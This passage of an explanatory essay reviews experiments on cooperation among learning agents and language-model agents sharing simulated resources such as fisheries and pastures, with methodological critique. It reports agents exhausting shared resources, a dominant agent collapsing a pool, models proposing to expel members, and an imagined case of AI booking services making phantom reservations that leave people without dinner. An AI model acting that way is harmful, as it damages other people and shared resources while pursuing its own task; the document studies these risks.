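| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 2 of 10 |
| Own reward only | 0.12 | 0 of 10 |

With the average reward, one agent cleaned and the other ate in every trial, the same kind of division Jaques and colleagues found. In the ordinary version of the game, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 trials with the combined reward and in 3 with inequity aversion.

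The combination therefore seems to solve the problem of the hungry cleaner, at least for pairs. Results from varying altruism and fairness separately support this explanation. More altruism led to more cleaning, but extreme altruism made the shares very unequal. More concern for fairness made the shares more equal and had little effect on total cleaning.

The evidence for larger groups is much weaker. In Harvest, pairs with the combined reward earned 0.72 points per step, compared with 0.49 for selfish pairs, but this comparison used only one random seed. When five agents played Harvest, changing the weight on fairness made no significant difference over most of the range tested. The researchers also chose the best α and ρ for each game, so the same values may not work in another game.

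### When altruism makes the worst case worse

Altruism can also keep a group in a bad arrangement that selfish agents would leave. Suppose two goats each live beside their own waterhole. A goat uses 2 units of energy to drink for every goat at the waterhole, including itself, and 3 units to walk to the other waterhole. If both drink at home, they use 4 units in total. If each has instead learned to drink at the other's waterhole, each uses 5 units, for a total of 10.

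A selfish goat would start drinking at home because that lowers its own cost to 4. The other goat's cost would then rise to 7, so it would go home too, and both costs would fall to 2. A fully altruistic goat would stay where it is, because moving alone would raise the total cost from 10 to 11. Two altruistic goats could lower the total only by moving at the same time.

Game theorists call this a congestion game, because a resource costs more to use as more agents use it. They measure the worst case by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, found that altruism can increase it. If costs rise in a straight line with the number of users, and each agent gives a weight of α to the total cost and 1 − α to its own, the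 highest possible price of anarchy is

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α)

This is 2.5 for selfish agents, 2.8 when α is 0.5, and 3 for agents that consider only the total.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) show in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* that the effect of altruism on the worst-case bound depends on the game. Altruism leaves the bound unchanged in a class of games where players choose resources to increase a shared benefit. It improves the bound in congestion games where every agent has the same options and each option is a single resource. The goats' game isn't one of these, because each goat has a different waterhole nearby.

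When there are so many agents that each has a negligible effect, as with cars on a road network, the worst-case inefficiency depends on how many are altruistic and disappears if all of them are. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, analysed a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic. For one class of networks, altruism could do the most harm when exactly half of the traffic was altruistic. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) reaches a more favourable conclusion about the same broad class, as its title indicates, so harm is not inevitable there.

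These bounds describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, and learners may never reach it. In the Cleanup and Harvest experiments, rewards that also depended on other agents usually raised the group's total. But the researchers had searched for weights that worked well, so their results are closer to a good case than to a typical one.

### Sharing the food itself

A prosocial reward changes what an agent learns to do, but it doesn't feed agents that go without. A designer could also make agents share part of what they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculated how much agents would need to share for cooperation to be each agent's best choice, whatever the others did.

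In their two-player example, an agent can act selfishly and gain 1 point, or cooperate and give the other agent 3 points. If each agent keeps a share s of its points and hands over the rest, it earns s by acting selfishly and 3(1 − s) by cooperating, so cooperation is better as long as s is less than three quarters. The limit is lower in a larger group where the 3 points are divided among all the other agents. It is three fifths for three agents and, by the same calculation, a sixth for a flock of 16 sheep. The limit stays at three quarters if each agent's cooperation helps just one neighbour, and that neighbour shares with the agent that helps it.

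In a simulated ecosystem, sharing points would still leave the cleaners in Cleanup without apples, so the agents would have to share the food. Sharing food changes the simulation's physics as well as the reward. On the pasture, if the program pooled all the food and divided it equally, each agent would eat most when the total effort was 6. All three would then get 12 units whichever of them grazed, so an agent would no longer lose offspring by grazing less. Willis and colleagues propose that agents agree to share voluntarily, but the agreement has to be binding. Otherwise, an agent that took its share of the pool without contributing would eat more than the others and leave more offspring.

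## How far the results of toy ecosystems can be trusted

An experimenter who changes the sheep's reward and then finds fewer goats has to rule out other causes. The simplest precaution is to change one term in one species' reward without changing the physics, the other species' rewards or the amount of training. Few of the experiments described so far did this. Jiang and colleagues changed two species' rewards at once in their test on species A, and the PredPreyGrass project multiplied both species' rewards by ten.

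Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues came close to this standard in their study of language models that share an energy reserve, although they varied the physics and not a reward. In the main experiment they changed only how fast the reserve refilled. A condition with plenty of energy served as a negative control, where the effect should be absent if the explanation is right. The models left the reserve healthy there, so their instructions alone can't explain why they drained it when energy was scarce. The researchers also counted each run as a single observation, because agents that draw on one reserve affect each other. Similarly, a run with 500 sheep gives only one observation of flock size.

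### Retraining and counting

Rerunning one trained flock can't replace training several. Suppose the average number of sheep has a standard deviation of 10 between separately trained flocks, and also of 10 between runs of the same flock. With one flock and 50 runs, the standard error of the overall average is √(10² + 10²/50), or 10.1 sheep. With ten flocks and five runs each, it is √(10²/10 + 10²/50), or 3.5 sheep. The second design is about three times as precise for the same total number of runs.

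*Social Priors* (2026) uses a design of this kind to study language models in a simulated fishery. The researchers trained each cooperative or antisocial version of a model three times and ran each trained version with five random seeds. But they trained the reference model only once, so the study can't show how much that model would vary with retraining. The altered model also always took the fifth seat in mixed groups, so the seat itself may have affected the results.

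Three training runs are few, since a significant result was hard to get even with Palak's five models per reward. With ten models per reward, the twenty models from two rewards can be divided into two equal groups in 184,756 ways, compared with 252 for five per reward, so even a moderate difference has a fair chance of being statistically significant.

Results also depend on when a study counts the animals. In the Lotka-Volterra example that began with 150 prey and 50 predators, the prey swing between about 63 and 150, so a count at the last step could give any number in that range. The average over a full cycle is always 100. A study should report averages over many cycles, and report extinctions separately because the averages may not reveal them. If one reward leaves 20 goats in every run, and another leaves 40 goats in half the runs and none in the rest, the average is 20 for both.

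### A coexistence score that misleads

A high coexistence score can result from a large map and a short run. In the meadow model, when shaping raises the sheep's attack rate only from 0.02 to 0.021, the goats still die out, but slowly. If the meadow starts with 25 animals, half of them goats, the number of goats in the equations falls below one after about 660 units of time. On a meadow 40 times as large, which starts with 500 goats, about eight remain after 1,000 units. An experimenter who stopped both runs at 1,000 units would record extinction on the small map and coexistence on the large one, although the goats on the large map would be gone by about 1,440 units.

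Running a simulation for longer exposes some errors, and changing the map exposes others. The prey in the Leiden thesis survived by packing into a corner. They couldn't do this on a map whose edges join up, where an animal that leaves on the right reappears on the left. Small maps can also reverse a result, as they did for the weakest species in the simulations by Avelino and colleagues.

### Changing the attack rate directly

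Even a careful comparison of two rewards doesn't show how the reward changed the populations. To find out, the experimenter needs a control in which the sheep keep their old policy but the program raises their attack rate, for example by letting them clear more grass per bite. If the new reward and the larger bite raise the attack rate equally and lead to the same sheep and goat populations, the reward probably changed the populations by raising the attack rate.

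If the results differ, the reward also changed something else. In an earlier example, sheep that learned to graze faster also watched less for wolves, and the goats displaced them. Sheep with a wider bite and their old caution would drive out the goats instead, even at the same attack rate on grass.

No published ecosystem simulation appears to have combined all of these checks. Most results in the earlier sections therefore show that a population changed under particular settings, but give weaker evidence of why it changed.

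### From a simulated meadow to a real one

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would only test a simulated meadow. Real animals take time to grow up, but a newborn sheep in Mesa's model can breed on the next step. Such delays can change how a population behaves. The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson published an equation in 1948 in which crowding slows growth only after a delay. In this equation, a population that would grow at a rate of 0.1 per month without crowding cycles indefinitely, instead of settling at a steady size, if the delay is longer than about 16 months.

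Most of the simulators also lack seasons, which in Stevenson's model allowed two competitors to coexist for hundreds of thousands of generations. They contain only two or three species, while in a larger food web it is often uncertain even whether one species indirectly helps or harms another. And where all the sheep share one policy, they have no inherited differences in behaviour, such as caution, for selection to act on. Real flocks do have such differences, so a change in behaviour that harms individuals might not last.

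Real animals also have no designer who sets their rewards. The nearest equivalent may be an experiment from the 1970s, in which researchers fed coyotes sheep meat laced with lithium chloride, which made them ill, in the hope that they would stop killing sheep. Like a change of reward, this changed how attractive the food was without changing how much energy a sheep contained. Later field trials gave conflicting results on whether it protected flocks, so even the first link, from reward to behaviour, is hard to establish outdoors.

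### What a simple model can establish

The best argument for simple models is that they can test whether a mechanism is possible. One working model in which a reward for sheep harms goats that the sheep never touch is enough to show that such harm is possible. Simple models also make it easier to find the assumption responsible for a result. Better grazing shrinks the flock when sparse grass regrows slowly, but not in Mesa's model, where each patch regrows after a fixed delay. The role of regrowth would be hard to discover in a simulation with 50 species and realistic weather.

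The argument against trusting toy ecosystems is that a modeller with enough free parameters can produce almost any outcome. The physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that Enrico Fermi dismissed one of Dyson's calculations in 1953 by quoting John von Neumann, who used to say that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. The same objection applies to the meadow, where a modeller could choose the settings to get any of three endings. When the sheep learn to graze better, the goats die out if nothing else changes, survive if there are also shrubs to eat, and win if the sheep's death rate rises enough.

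One simulated displacement shows that displacement can happen, but gives almost no information about how often it would. To estimate that, a modeller has to choose plausible ranges for the settings in advance, run the model across them and report how often each outcome occurs. Measurements from a real population narrow the ranges, but a good fit to those measurements is weak evidence for the model unless it also correctly predicts something the modeller didn't use to fit it.

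Comparing different models is another possible safeguard. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that no model can be general, realistic and precise at once, and that a result deserves more trust when several models with different simplifications produce it. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the models might all share the same false assumption. In the models of overexploitation, for example, the energy reserve, the apples in Harvest and the grass in the equations all recover slowly when little is left, so their shared result doesn't show what happens where food returns at a fixed rate.

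Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe a similar trade-off for simulations of AI agents: a simulation has to be accurate enough to predict real behaviour but simple enough to analyse. Running a large population of the most advanced models would also cost too much. They suggest that smaller models might stand in for larger ones in a restricted setting, but researchers would then have to check the results against real deployments.

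### When AI agents resemble an ecological population

An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. The results from the meadow could apply to such agents if they share a scarce resource, if success makes them more numerous or more widely used, and if others adapt to them. Each condition holds only in some settings.

Some deployed agents share a scarce resource. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI assistants using an online service with limited capacity, where heavy use by some slows it down for everyone. It also cites a real case in which programs collecting training data overloaded several small code-hosting websites and took them offline. But the owner of a service can add servers, charge for use or limit each customer, and none of this happens in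 the simulated meadow. Many things that agents use, such as a published document, also don't run out.

Success can also increase a deployed agent's numbers, but these depend on companies copying it, customers buying access to it and developers retiring it, rather than on breeding. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to duplicate, so a developer can spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. A popular agent could therefore multiply much faster than any sheep. However, the behavior that earns an agent reward in training may not attract customers, and a developer may retire a successful agent because a newer one is ready. The developer can also bring back a retired agent if it keeps the files, whereas an extinct species can't recover.

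The third condition, adaptation by others, probably holds most widely. Competing companies retrain their systems, and people change how they work. Unlike the simulated goats, which can't keep the sheep out of the meadow, people can also change the rules. For example, the operator of a shared service can block a company's agents if they take too much of it.

### Language models that share a fishery

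Experiments with language models mostly test the first condition. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and discuss them, and the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. The five agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

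If an agent leaves a ton of fish in a depleted lake, that ton grows to two, but the agent's equal share of them is only 0.4 tons. This is the same social dilemma as in the meadow. Piatti and colleagues also presented it as a story about a pasture and one about a polluted river, and ran each of the three stories five times per model. Most models nearly always exhausted the resource. The best, GPT-4o, sustained it for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs (53.3%).

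In one variation, which resembles a change to one individual's reward, four agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3% (5 of 15 runs), but a difference of three runs could easily be chance (p is about 0.46 on a standard test of the two proportions). The newcomer also knew nothing of the group's earlier history, so the experiment changed two things at once.

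Agents did better when their prompt included what would happen if everyone took a certain amount. In the version shown in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), the prompt gives the amount above which the resource would shrink the next month. This hint supplies much of the reasoning that the test is meant to measure, so *Theory of Scene* leaves it out. That paper also defines survival as the share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasts. A group that always exhausts the lake after six rounds would score 50% by that definition and 0% in GovSim, so survival rates from the two can't be compared.

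The fishery is not an especially hard problem for agents that learn from rewards. In *Kant-Q* (2026), a learning program that chooses one action for all five agents kept the lake alive for all 12 months, and each agent caught 120 tons, the maximum sustainable total. In another of the paper's tests, agents caught 113 tons on average, but shared the catch unequally and overused the lake in 16% of cases. These programs may have succeeded where many language models failed because only the programs had trained on the fishery.

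### Newer models, unequal power and starvation

Newer experiments change which agents can take fish and what happens to those that get none. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) designed a related game in which four agents share a pool of $120 that doubles after each round, up to its limit. Taking $3 earns an agent 1 point but lowers all four agents' scores by 0.75 points each, because they also earn points for what is left in the pool. The agent that takes the money therefore gains 0.25 points overall, while the other three lose 2.25 between them.

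Groups of four equal GPT-5 agents sustained the pool in all five runs, as did groups in which one agent, the "boss", chose last after seeing what the others took. When Borah removed the limit on how much that agent could take and called it a "king", the pool collapsed in all five runs, after 3.8 rounds on average. GPT-4o groups survived every run even with a king, so the effect depends on the model.

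Borah changed what an agent could take but not the formula for points, so the experiment is more like the attack-rate control than a change of reward. It is good evidence that one agent's power can decide a group's fate. Across eleven models, the pool also collapsed sooner when the dominant agent took a larger share, but this is partly arithmetic, because an agent that takes everything ends the game at once.

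Agents cannot starve in either game. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds starvation to GovSim's fishery. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that catches less uses its savings, and leaves the game permanently if they run out. In some runs the agents could also write laws as short computer programs, vote on them and be bound by those that passed. Laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. Rehm tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times in each setting.

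| Experiment | Setting | Runs | What had to last | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | GPT-4o, equal agents | 15 | The resource | 53.3% |
| Piatti and colleagues | GPT-4o, selfish newcomer | 15 | The resource | 33.3% |
| Borah | GPT-5, equal agents | 5 | The resource | 100% |
| Borah | GPT-5, one unlimited agent | 5 | The resource | 0% |
| Rehm | Plentiful fish, no laws | 40 | The resource, with no agent starving | 52.5% |
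| Rehm | Plentiful fish, laws | 40 | The resource, with no agent starving | 75.0% |
| Rehm | Too few fish for five, no laws | 40 | The resource, with no agent starving | 0% |
| Rehm | Too few fish for five, laws | 40 | The resource, with no agent starving | 2.5% |

The apparent benefit of laws when fish were plentiful is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons (p = 0.21). The result is clearer in the harshest setting, where the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply 28 units per round, enough for four agents. On average, only 0.45 agents were left at the end, with or without laws. Like the sheep that overgrazed, the agents consumed so much that far fewer survived than the resource could have supported.

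The agents often proposed laws that would have left fewer members to feed, but rarely passed them. Laws that named a member to expel made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those passed. In a separate test, Rehm put versions of one such law to the models. They approved it 8% of the time when the ballot named the victim and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. Adding one sentence to the prompt could also increase the models' willingness to remove themselves, from 2.5% to 91%. Results this sensitive to wording are a poor guide to how the same models would behave under different instructions.

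### Does success spread selfish agents?

None of these groups can grow, so they can't show whether success makes a type of agent more common. Willis and colleagues tested that more directly. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for three games, instructing them to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The models then turned the strategies into code, which made it practical to run hundreds of agents.

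In the common-pool game, agents harvest a shared stock for 20 rounds. Each can take a restrained amount or twice as much. If everyone takes the smaller amount, the stock recovers fully. If everyone takes the larger amount from a full stock, it is permanently depleted after one round.

The simulation had 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. After several games, each user compared payoffs with a randomly chosen user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

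1/(1 + exp(−(π_other − π_own)))

where the payoffs π run from 0 to 1. A user whose peer earned 0.1 more would switch 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they had earned the same. The advantage in each generation is small, but the researchers ran 2,000 generations, with occasional random changes, and repeated the whole process 100 times.

| Game | Group-minded users, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
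|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible (0%) to the highest (100%). Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups do better because some consist entirely of group-minded agents, which earn high payoffs that lead other users to copy them. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four has no selfish member. This almost never happens in groups of 64, so selfish agents almost always have someone to exploit.

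Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how an instruction to individuals changes a whole population. It supports the idea that success can spread behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. But as in Malthusian reinforcement learning, the number of users is constant, so agents gain a larger share without becoming more numerous. Attitude also isn't the only cause of the poor results. In the common-pool game, groups of 64 Gemini strategies reached only about 50% welfare even when all of them were meant to be group-minded.

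The agents can't communicate, recognise one another or revise their strategies, and the users care only about payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that real customers also have habits and switching costs. They present the results as a sign of risk, not as a prediction of what deployed assistants will do.

### Selection pressures and unstable dynamics

Hammond and colleagues describe selection on AI systems at two levels. They compare training, which adjusts a single system, to the development of one organism. Developers, customers and regulators then decide which systems to use, copy or ban, and this resembles natural selection. Either process can favour traits that nobody intended.

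Competition is probably especially risky when it rewards agents for doing better than others. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. An agent judged on its own score should not do this, but an agent judged on its lead over the rival should, because its lead grows by 2 points. A developer who kept only the top-ranked agents could therefore select for spite without explicitly rewarding it.

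Whether selection for success makes agents more selfish also depends on the language model behind them. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game about giving, and successful strategies were passed to later generations. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Cooperation among GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time.

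Hammond and colleagues also warn of destabilising dynamics, in which agents that respond to each other produce runaway or unpredictable behaviour. These include cycles, like those of predators and prey, and phase transitions, where a small change in conditions abruptly changes the whole system's behaviour. In some simple learning games, behaviour becomes chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to completely different outcomes. Chaos is more common in games with more agents. Hammond and colleagues, writing in early 2025, knew of no case of it among the most advanced AI systems.

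The main real example cited is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to one another. Later studies found that high-frequency trading programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. The example shows that automated agents can amplify a disturbance faster than people can react. Those programs followed much simpler rules than current AI agents do. The number of programs also did not depend on how well they traded during the crash, so the crash provides little evidence about selection.

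### When success provokes a response

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists many possible problems. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that a more general problem is that developers usually train and test AI systems as if the rest of the world will stay the same. Once such a system starts to exploit a pattern in other people's behaviour, those people have a reason to change it. The more heavily the system exploits the pattern, the sooner the pattern disappears.

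They illustrate the argument with an imagined Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI booking services reserve tables that nobody may use, so that they can always offer their customers a seat. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and prices rise with the apparent demand. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables while hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though every system did what its designers asked. This is a social dilemma like the one in the meadow.

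The paper's mathematical argument divides the effect of a more aggressive policy into two parts: the change in the system's performance if everyone else behaves as before, and the change due to their responses. These correspond to the frozen and adaptive effects in a simulated ecosystem, although they measure performance instead of population size. If a service gains 5 seats a night from phantom bookings while restaurants behave as before, but then loses 8 because they respond by overbooking, it has a net loss of 3 seats a night.

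The proof assumes that the others' responses harm the system by more than it gains. It shows what follows when success provokes a strong, hostile response, but not how often that happens. Responses can also help, as in the stag hunt, where a selfish player that kept meeting a willing hunter learned to hunt too, and both did better. Restaurants could also respond to the bookings by charging a deposit, which would end the problem.

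Trivedi and colleagues answer several objections, including the claim that a single, well-designed AI system would be safer than many that interact. They reply that even a single system would have to deal with people, institutions and other software once it was in use. This counters the idea that one system avoids the problems of interaction, but it doesn't show that many systems would be safer.

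A second objection is that competition will favour cooperative systems, because customers and regulators will reject the others. The reply is that competition does this only if agents meet the same partners repeatedly, recognise them and punish cheating, while many AI systems interact anonymously. The results of Willis and colleagues fit this reply, since their anonymous agents did badly in large groups. But their games were designed without reputation or communication. Joel Leibo is also an author of both papers and of Hammond and colleagues' report, so the three are not fully independent.

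Sceptics also say that AI systems have not yet caused a disaster of this kind. Trivedi and colleagues point to pricing programs that learned to keep prices high, recommendation systems that increased polarisation, and the 2010 crash. They argue that waiting for a clear disaster would make it much harder to change course. The pricing programs are the most relevant example because they show programs adapting to one another at other people's expense. The crash is weaker support, given what later studies found about its cause.

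The last objection is that a capable enough system could predict how everyone will respond. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a prediction can change the behaviour it predicts, as happens in financial markets, and that a new system creates situations unlike any in its training data. These are good reasons to expect errors, but they don't rule out useful predictions about narrow questions, such as how restaurants will react to false bookings.

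One proposal is to test AI systems among other agents that adapt to them, instead of on fixed tests. Adding a comparison with agents that can't adapt would make this much like the freeze-then-release test for sheep and goats. The test would have the same weakness as the simulated meadow, because its result would depend on whether the simulated agents respond as real people, companies and programs would.
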